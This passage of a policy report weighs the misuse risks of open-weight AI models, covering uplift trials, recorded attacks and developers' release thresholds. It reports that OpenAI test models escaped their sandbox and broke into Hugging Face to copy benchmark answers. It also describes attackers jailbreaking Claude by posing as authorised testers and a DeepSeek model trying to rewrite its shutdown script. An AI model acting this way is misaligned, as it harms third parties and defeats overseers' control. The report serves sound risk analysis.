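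Jia and her co-authors work at SecureBio, whose staff also took part in the hackathon, the computer-based trial, *ABC-Bench* and the reanalysis. Several worrying results from one organisation are weaker evidence than the same results from separate ones, although the studies describe their methods openly and SecureBio is involved so often because of its expertise.

### People who already have some training

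Studies of novices may miss people whom AI would help more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may be one such group, because they can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers. Scientists in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and specialists would mostly save time.

The planning trials fit this view. In OpenAI's trial, biologists improved more than students, though neither group's improvement was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 trial found a clear gain among people with PhD-level training. But nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of AI with trained biologists in a laboratory. This gap matters because trained biologists need less help to become dangerous. A trial of beginners could find no uplift even if the same model had removed the last obstacle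 for a graduate student.

But there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and most of these biologists could already learn what they need from colleagues and papers. The total risk therefore also depends on motive, as in Righetti's calculation.

### Expert forecasts

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at about 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell to 0.4% if AI reached that level but DNA orders had to be screened and AI models had stronger safeguards. Most of the experts had not expected AI to match the virologists for years, but o3 had already done so.

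The forecast assumes that a high test score brings real ability, and the laboratory trial gave reason to doubt this. Before the results came out, experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and misjudged the size of the difference.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports how forecasters would respond to a more worrying result. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to be twice as likely. The risk increases less than the skill, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and the ability to avoid being caught. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's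 results and each other's answers. This agreement is useful, but they could all be wrong because they relied on the same small body of evidence.

### What trials of closed models say about open weights

Few trials use open-weight models, partly because a laboratory trial takes months and is expensive, so researchers usually choose the most capable models available, which are closed. Developers of closed models also have reasons to run or pay for such research. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial. Developers of open-weight models have published much less. Meta, for instance, said it had run a trial with novices for Llama 4 but did not give the results.

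Hong and colleagues tested closed models without safety filters, so these are a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of equal ability. By April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, whose general score was not clearly different from that of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial. The trial is therefore indirect evidence that the open-weight models of early 2026 would have given most beginners only modest help in a laboratory.

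That inference has limits. A model can match another overall but be worse at reading photographs of an experiment or know less biology, especially if its developer filtered the training data. An attacker could also fine-tune an open-weight model on relevant papers. In the hackathon, extra training on virology papers made no noticeable difference, but Gopal and colleagues spent only about $20 on it. Most importantly, the best open-weight models of December 2026 are considerably more capable than Kimi K2.6, and no published laboratory trial has tested closed models that capable either.

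Even a perfect repeat of the trial would not measure the marginal risk of publishing weights, because its control group had no access to AI. A trial designed to inform the release decision would compare the new model with closed models that have safeguards and with older open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning exercise that took a small step in this direction by comparing the company's new open-weight model with Kimi K3, which people could already download.

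Doing the same in a laboratory would be very difficult, because the difference between two similar models is probably small. Suppose 10% of novices succeeded with the older model and 12% with the new one. A trial would need about 5,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, while Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80. Developers deciding whether to publish a particular model will therefore have to rely on cheaper tests of the models themselves, and use human trials to judge how reliable those tests are.

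## Recorded misuse and what it can show

Tests and trials measure what people could do with a model, while court cases, charities' reports and investigations by security companies record what people have done with one. These records cover only misuse that somebody noticed. By December 2026 they included sexual abuse imagery, espionage and malware that relied on open-weight models, but no mass-casualty attack.

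### Sexual abuse imagery from small image models

The clearest harm from open weights has come from image generators, not large language models. The best-known generator, Stable Diffusion, had its weights made public in 2022. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and make unlimited images offline.

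In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. The investigation began with a report from Instagram, where he had allegedly shared some of them. No company would have had anything to report if he had kept the images on his own computer.

Faking an image with photo-editing software took skill and time, and image models remove most of that work. A closed model with weak safeguards can cause similar harm. In January 2026 people used Grok, the closed model of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, on a large scale. xAI restricted the feature after an international outcry, but the developers of Stable Diffusion cannot restrict copies of their model on private computers.

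These cases are strong evidence for the access claim and, for this kind of abuse, the harm claim. They provide no evidence for the scaling claim, because the early versions of Stable Diffusion had only about a billion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has roughly 800 times as many.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware now sends requests to a language model while running. According to Google Cloud, the first such families that Google's threat researchers identified can generate malicious scripts on demand and rewrite their own code to avoid detection.

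In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported LameHug, an early example of malware that uses a language model. It sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and received commands for collecting documents from the victim's computer. The model contributed little, because a competent programmer could have put the same commands in the malware beforehand, although newly generated commands may be harder for antivirus software to recognise. LameHug reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so the attackers depended on a company that could cut them off.

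PromptLock avoided that dependence by using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through software for running models privately. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, so it is evidence that the design works but not that criminals have adopted it.

### Espionage with DeepSeek's models

The 2026 reports describe more substantial use. According to OODA Loop, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The groups mainly used open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, though TeamT5 could not always identify the model. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of more staff or new orders. CybersecAsia briefly describes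 several of the groups, and the last column of the table is a judgement based on those descriptions.

| Group | Model | Use | Would something else have served? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Writing exploit code | Probably a closed model, if the request looked like ordinary security work |
| Huapi | A Chinese model, believed to be DeepSeek | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system | Hard to judge without knowing which steps the model carried out |
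| Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Gathering about 1,000 internet addresses and mapping companies' domains | Yes, ordinary scanning tools |
| Slime22 | Claude Code | Working inside a Taiwanese technology firm after breaking in | A closed model did serve |

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a campaign in which the attacker gave the model a larger role, using a DeepSeek model to do the reasoning for an AI agent during the attack phase. Such automation replaces an operator's time more than it replaces a tool. The attacker also had several AI platforms to choose from.

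The best evidence that attackers wanted an open-weight model for its weaker safeguards comes from a China-linked campaign. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the operators built DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into the core of their operation. Deepwatch, describing what appears to be the same campaign, reports that the operators sent DeepSeek the reasoning tasks that Claude's safeguards restricted, then used Claude Code to run commands on the compromised machines and build phishing pages.

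DeepSeek evidently saved these attackers some trouble. But they also got Claude to cooperate by claiming to be authorised security testers, so with more effort they might have got it to do the rest of the work. Their use of both models suggests that the open-weight model added some marginal risk, but less than its share of the work would imply.

### What closed models have failed to prevent

Anthropic has disclosed that a China-aligned group used Claude Code against about 30 targets around the world. OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* summarises the disclosure and says the group used the model to automate exploiting flaws and stealing passwords and data. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

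Google has found malware called HONESTCUE that asks Gemini, its closed model, to write code for the next stage of an attack. Google Cloud also reports that Xanthorox, a service advertised on criminal marketplaces as an independent model, in fact depended on jailbroken commercial models. Google disables the accounts and projects it links to attackers, which it can do only because the requests pass through its computers. Bans do not stop attackers from opening new accounts, and misuse is increasing overall. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, the group was describing misuse on an "industrial scale".

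Terrorists have used closed models too. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism found that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. This does not show that the cell needed ChatGPT, since people were making bombs from written instructions long before language models existed.

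In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told her in interviews that it had begun using AI years earlier. She also cites a test in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. If closed models supply such plans, releasing a model's weights adds less to this danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the think tank CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

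### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, closed models were used to attack Hugging Face, which defended itself with help from an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. It began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes data. The agent then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the models the public downloads.

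Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced and the company's usual filters off. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers and broke in to copy them.

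Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so this was an accident rather than misuse. It is still evidence against assuming that closed weights keep a model contained. In late July, OpenAI said it had found no other intrusion of similar severity by its models. By October, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year, according to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026).

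To investigate, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It therefore ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

The open-weight model made the investigation faster and more private. Hugging Face expelled the intruder by conventional means, fixing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials. A closed model without the filters could probably have read the logs just as well. But Hugging Face was not in the categories of defenders who qualified for special access, according to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*. OpenAI has since admitted the company to its own programme.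 ORF America objects that this may help Hugging Face but not the next victim, whom nobody can identify in advance.

That is a good argument for having a capable open-weight model ready before an attack, as Hugging Face advises, but a weaker one for publishing every stronger model. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was well behind the attackers in hacking ability. Hugging Face also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports the criticism that Hugging Face is also a major distributor of models with no safety layer.

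### Why misuse of downloaded models is hard to count

OpenAI could link its models to the attack because its security team had noticed unusual activity on its own systems. If a criminal had run the same agent on downloaded weights, Hugging Face might have had no evidence beyond the traces on its own servers. Nobody oversees the use of released weights (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026), so no developer has a log that investigators could check.

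Investigators have often depended on attackers' mistakes, so more careful attackers would be missing from the record. Unit 42 learned that the attacker it was investigating was using DeepSeek because the AI agent started a file server in its own home directory and exposed its session logs. In the campaign that combined DeepSeek with Claude Code, researchers at the security company Hunt found an open directory containing the operators' logs and exploit scripts.

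A count of known cases could be misleading, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose attackers carry out 100 intrusions with closed models and 100 with open-weight models run on their own machines. If investigators identify the model in 40% of the first group and 5% of the second, the known cases would number 40 for closed models and 5 for open-weight models, even though attackers used both equally often.

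**recorded cases = actual cases × chance of identifying the model**

The record would then contain 40 cases with closed models and five with open-weight ones, even though the true numbers were equal. Nobody knows the detection rates, so no one can correct the count.

Knowing which model an attacker used does not show where it ran. An attacker can rent DeepSeek's models from DeepSeek or from a hosting company, and either may keep logs, though a foreign investigator may not be able to obtain them. Attackers can rule out such logs only by running the model on machines they control, including hijacked ones.

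### No catastrophe so far

Open-weight language models have been widely available since 2023, and no one has reported a catastrophe caused by one. Some people conclude that the risk is low. How much the quiet years tell us depends on how often we would have expected a catastrophe. If the chance is p each year and the years are independent, then:

**chance of n quiet years = (1 − p)^n**

| Yearly probability | Three quiet years | Five quiet years | Ten quiet years |
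|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The first two rows are roughly Righetti's estimates of the annual chance of a deliberately caused epidemic, first without highly capable AI and then with it. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely, and then saw five years without such an epidemic, should lower the probability of the 1% figure from 50% to about 49%. If the annual chance were 1%, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would fall below one in 20 only after about 300 years.

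Years without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against predictions of frequent catastrophe than against predictions of rare ones. Someone who starts out thinking that a yearly chance of 50% and one of 1% are equally likely to be right should give the 50% figure a probability of only about 3% after five years without a catastrophe.

The calculation also overstates the strength of the track record as evidence, because it treats every year alike. The models of 2023 could do far less than those of late 2026, so their harmlessness is weak evidence that newer ones are safe. If the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November had created a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance of a first month without one would still have been about 99.9%.

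A short period without reported misuse is better evidence about smaller, more frequent harms, such as ordinary intrusions, but only if investigators would notice them. Suppose a new model caused an average of four extra intrusions a month, occurring independently. The chance of a month with none would be e^(−4), or about 2%. If investigators traced only one intrusion in 20 to the model, they would expect to find 0.2 a month, and the chance of finding none would be e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Lambert's observation that little had visibly changed a month after the release of GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence unless detection is good. The Decoder quotes AISI's view that the hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and a month without reported misuse is very little evidence about a risk that lasts for years.

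In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose writing and refining detailed catastrophe scenarios so that analysts can assign probabilities to them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Such prices would make assumptions explicit and easier to dispute. They would still rest on judgements about how many people would attempt an attack, which was the weakest part of Righetti's calculation.

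### Nine predictions about the first major attack

Researchers can also learn from events by stating in advance what they expect. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Juelich and their co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center (October 2026), examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

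Casper told Pazzanese that the group counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on frontier AI. He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

That expectation would be wrong if they used a well-guarded closed model, but this would be hard to prove because almost any safeguards would look poor after a successful attack. The test would be fairer if the authors or an outside body rated each leading model's safeguards beforehand. The expectation also can't settle the dispute over open weights, because an attack with either kind of model would be consistent with it.

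The predictions concern the form of an attack, not its likelihood, so another year without an attack would neither confirm nor refute them. Even after an attack, investigators would have to work out which model the attackers had used, which could be difficult if it ran on a private machine. They would also have to work out whether the model had made a difference. In the New Delhi case, for example, the cell's use of ChatGPT does not establish that AI enabled the bombing.

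## How developers decide whether to release weights

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can know how people will misuse it. Some use an absolute threshold, which means they won't release any model with a specified dangerous capability, even if similar models are already available. Others use a relative threshold, which allows a release if the model adds little to what people can already get. Some publish no rule. OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek have all mixed both tests, so it often matters which one takes priority when the results differ.

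### OpenAI's two tests for gpt-oss

OpenAI applied both an absolute and a relative test to gpt-oss in 2025. It checked whether malicious fine-tuning could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

Because gpt-oss passed both tests, its release doesn't show whether OpenAI would release a model that reached the High threshold but was no more capable than a rival's open-weight model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, partly covers this case. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe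 harm.

### Meta's thresholds

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios if it could not reduce the risk. It would keep a model in-house if the model gave significant help towards such a scenario without enabling it. Meta could release models below that level.

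The word "uniquely" makes the top threshold depend partly on what other models are available. If two companies each build a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, only the first to publish could be uniquely enabling the attack. The threshold therefore gets harder to reach as other developers release stronger models, even if Meta's framework stays the same.

It is hard to tell from Meta's later decisions how much the framework mattered. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, then published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. A company may keep a model closed because the model is dangerous or to sell access to it, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

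### Moonshot's release of Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, days after the British and American governments published their assessment of its hacking ability. Whether the release was reckless depends on which rule one applies to the governments' results.

A rule against releasing models that can break into a whole practice network unaided would have blocked Kimi K3, which did so in one of ten attempts. A rule that compared it with the best closed models would have allowed its release, because those models were far better at building browser exploits. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 was clearly more capable than GLM-5.2.

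Moonshot had no published threshold that would show which of these comparisons it cared about. It reportedly removed hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so it evidently gives some thought to hacking. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to weaken the hacking skills of their advanced models. But a developer can take such measures without deciding how much hacking skill would be too much.

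### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek has come closest to publishing a complete rule for open weights. Its 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* begins by reaffirming the company's commitment to open weights and treats the risks of release, not openness itself, as the problem. DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API.

The policy covers four areas of risk:

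- cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones;
- chemical and biological weapons, including whether a model makes them easier to design, obtain or release;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or important decision-makers;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

The last area includes a model copying or improving itself, resisting changes to its goals and seeking power, according to 赵's Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (2026).

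In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For example, a model that can deceive people may have no tendency to do so (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek repeats the tests without its online service's filters. This is the right condition to test, although it is milder than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. The published accounts of the policy don't mention a requirement to simulate an attacker's retraining.

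DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models available through an interface.

| Tier | Capability in a given area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without external safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
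| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, recorded internally; committee approval |

A model gets a separate tier in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. ChinaTechNews explains that this is because a model that is weaker than the leading models on average could still be among the most dangerous in one field.

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk left after safeguards. The five red lines across the four areas come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Each depends on where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*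 (2026).

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the staff who evaluate a model independent of those who manage its release, and to publish a statement with each future model describing the risks it assessed and its reasons for releasing the model.

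These commitments are useful, but outsiders would struggle to check the most important one. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its analysis of the safety margin. It could therefore release an L3 model and state that the margin was sufficient, without giving anyone else a way to check. Liu (刘) also doubts that companies will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

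### How the tiers would apply to existing models

The choice of test can change a model's tier. If Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had set the frontier, GLM-5.3 would have been L3 for finding known vulnerabilities and L2 for building exploits. DeepSeek's rule needs a way to combine such results, and the strictest way would be to use the worst result.

The strongest restriction would probably apply rarely, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unless DeepSeek catches up, its best models will usually be L2 or lower. A model can be worrying in absolute terms and still be far below L3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, broke into a practice network with basic defences even though it was well behind the best closed models. Most of the policy's effect will therefore depend on how seriously the committee treats L2.

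The tier definitions also depend on closed models being ahead. If an open-weight model took the lead in some area, a new model that was weaker than it but stronger than the best closed model would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3. This has not happened in hacking, but a careful rule would specify that the stricter tier applies.

### Whether the policy is still in force

DeepSeek's policy was on its website for about a day. 观察者网 reported on 4 December that the company had taken the document down, and published pictures of the transparency page before and after the removal. Its report relied on copies that other people had saved. The document was almost certainly genuine, since several news organisations had already described it from the company's site, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) linked directly to the file.

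By 5 December no news report had explained the removal or said the document had been restored, and 观察者网 appeared to be the only outlet to have noticed. DeepSeek may have been correcting a mistake, reconsidering the policy or responding to developers' fears that it would stop publishing weights. Removing a summary doesn't necessarily cancel the internal rules it describes, so the policy's status is uncertain. The policy promised a risk statement with every model, so DeepSeek's next major release will be better evidence of whether it still applies.

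### Concordia AI's test of a DeepSeek model

About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI released the evaluation in which a DeepSeek model, apparently V4 Pro, tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model tried this in 40% of runs without the provider's guardrails. That is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release weights, and it supports DeepSeek's plan to test models without their filters.

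The result does not show that the model could escape anyone's control. Changing a script that testers have left within reach takes little skill, and a model that did so might still be unable to survive on the internet or stop its owner from switching off the computer. DeepSeek's tiers compare capabilities, not the inclination this test measured, so a weak model that often resists shutdown would be L1 and would face only the ordinary safety assessment before release.

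The 40% rate is also not enough to place the model in a tier. To do that, Concordia would need to run the same test on the strongest open-weight and closed models. If those models tried to change the script just as often, releasing this one would add little to the problem, though the problem would be more widespread than this model's result alone shows.

Concordia plays a large part in how Chinese developers judge these risks. It tested DeepSeek's model, helped write the red lines that DeepSeek adopted, and worked with three Z.ai employees on Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models. Its involvement gives the companies a shared method, so a mistake in that method could affect several of them at once.

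### What happens when several developers use a relative rule

The earlier objection to relative rules was that many small increases can add up. DeepSeek's tiers add another problem, because how much scrutiny a model receives depends on the order in which developers publish.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100 on a combined hacking test, the best closed model scores 140, and a full analysis would put the red line at 130. (DeepSeek's red lines are not single scores, but the simplification doesn't affect the point.) Developers A and B follow DeepSeek's rule, and developer C has no rule.

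| Release, in order | Score | Best open-weight score beforehand | Tier | Red-line analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first model | 112 | 100 | L2 | Yes, and it passes |
| B's model | 111 | 112 | L1 | No |
| C's model | 134 | 112 | None | No |
| A's second model | 132 | 134 | L1 | No |

B avoids the analysis because A published first. A's second model is above the red line but gets only the ordinary assessment, because C has already published a stronger one. If A had finished the model before C's release, it would have been L2, and the analysis would have stopped it. In effect, the least cautious developer sets the level below which the others skip the closer analysis.

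Progress by closed developers has a similar effect at the top. A model that scores 145 is L3 while the frontier is at 140. If a closed developer then reaches 160, the model drops to L2, although it is no less dangerous. A developer could therefore avoid the L3 conditions by waiting a few months.

Measurement errors make this worse. Imagine that three developers each have a model with a true score of 104, against 100 for the best open-weight model, and that their tests have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each has about a 21% chance of measuring its model below 100 and treating it as L1. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

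**1 − (1 − 0.21)³ ≈ 51%**

The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will release weights it should have withheld. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic tester in effect decides for everyone, and its release raises the baseline for other developers.

### Why a relative rule may still be reasonable

The last line of the table shows the best argument for DeepSeek's rule. With C's model already available, withholding A's would protect people only if A's were cheaper, easier to run or better at some part of an attack than C's. Customers and researchers who would have preferred A's model would lose out.

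Relative tests are also easier to carry out. Nobody knows exactly what score on a biology test would show that a model is dangerous, but developers can fairly easily find out which of two models scores higher. If a test exaggerates the abilities of both models equally, the comparison will still be right. OpenAI relied on this when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

A relative rule also saves effort, because few open-weight releases set a new record for general ability. A developer using a rule like DeepSeek's could review most models quickly and reserve its experts' time for the few that might add something new, as long as it checked each area of risk separately.

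These arguments support using comparisons to decide how closely to examine a model, but they are less convincing as a reason to skip the red-line analysis altogether. DeepSeek could close the gap by requiring that analysis for every model above a fixed level, whatever its tier. If the level were 120, A would have had to analyse its second model and might then have withheld it, even though it added very little risk. A would have to accept that possibility for the red line to have any effect.

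### Releasing a model in stages

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers share no standard for deciding when or how to publish the weights of advanced models. It proposes tiered release, in which a developer widens access to a model only as it demonstrates that doing so is safe. Before publishing the weights, a developer can sell access through its own service and give selected researchers or defenders fuller access. Z.ai did something similar when it gave security partners a two-week head start with GLM-5.3.

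Developers have better options than releasing everything or nothing, but some are harder to reverse than others. A developer can close a partner's account on its own service, but a partner who has the weights can leak them, as happened with LLaMA in 2023. If 50 partners each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. Partners who only need to search for software flaws could use a restricted service instead. Researchers who want to study a model's internals would need either the weights or a secure facility where they could work on them.

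A delay also has to be long enough for defenders to act. Two weeks may be enough for a browser maker to fix a list of flaws, but not for thousands of hospitals to install the fixes. Tying each step of a release to a result, such as the repair of the flaws that partners have found, would be more sensible than tying it to a date.

### Asking who the attackers are

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) proposes that developers profile likely attackers before they publish a model, while they can still match safeguards to the people who might misuse it. DeepSeek's red lines already include the source of a threat, and OpenAI profiled one kind of attacker for its gpt-oss tests.

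An average can hide who benefits most from a model, as these invented figures for one year show.

| Attackers | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with it | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9 |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 10% | 12% | 4 |
| State hackers | 50 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Novices account for nine of the 13 extra attacks even though 99% of their attempts still fail. A developer that tested the model only with experts would miss most of the harm. It would also miss a possible remedy. Hosting sites could decline to distribute ready-made "uncensored" copies of the model, which novices are more likely than states to depend on.

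The number of attempts matters as much as the success rates, but developers rarely know that number. Attacker profiles can also leave out well-meaning people whose work could help an attacker, such as the biology start-up in METR's objection to OpenAI's test. An attacker who downloaded the start-up's retrained model would be far more capable than the profile assumed.

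## How governments have tested the claim in making policy

Governments know no more than developers about how many people will attempt an attack, but they can demand evidence from every developer. They can also decide who bears the burden of proof, either by allowing the release of weights until officials show that it is dangerous or by requiring developers to show first that it is safe. The United States, the European Union and China have assigned this burden differently, and American policy has changed several times since 2023.

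### The American inquiry of 2024

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department assigned the study to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In February 2024 NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) asked the public about the risks and benefits of such models and how the government should regulate them. NTIA received 332 responses.

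The order's definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This was sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024) compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended monitoring because the evidence on marginal risk was too limited to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

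The NTIA reasoned that a ban would prevent much of the research needed to settle the question, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. A ban based on size would also miss one of the clearest harms, because the image models that people use to make sexual abuse material have far fewer than ten billion parameters. Some respondents argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes this as still unclear.

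The NTIA put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions. It wrote that limits on access should require "significant evidence of risk", and that the government should consider acting once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

The NTIA acknowledged that such evidence may arrive too late. Its solution was to watch the best closed models for early signs of what open-weight models would soon be able to do. It called the time between a capability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones the "policymaking runway", and noted that restrictions work best if imposed before any open-weight model has the capability.

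The inquiry took nine months from Biden's order to the final report, but in 2026 the leading open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. A government that began a similar inquiry when it saw a dangerous skill in a closed model would probably finish after people could already download a model with the same skill. So monitoring can work only if officials decide beforehand what they will do about each result.

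### What would trigger a restriction

The NTIA recommended that the government choose indicators for each risk, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. It illustrated the method with a grid for the risk that AI helps more people make a weapon. Officials would assess how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The grid's cells show what the government could consider restricting.

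| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
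| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
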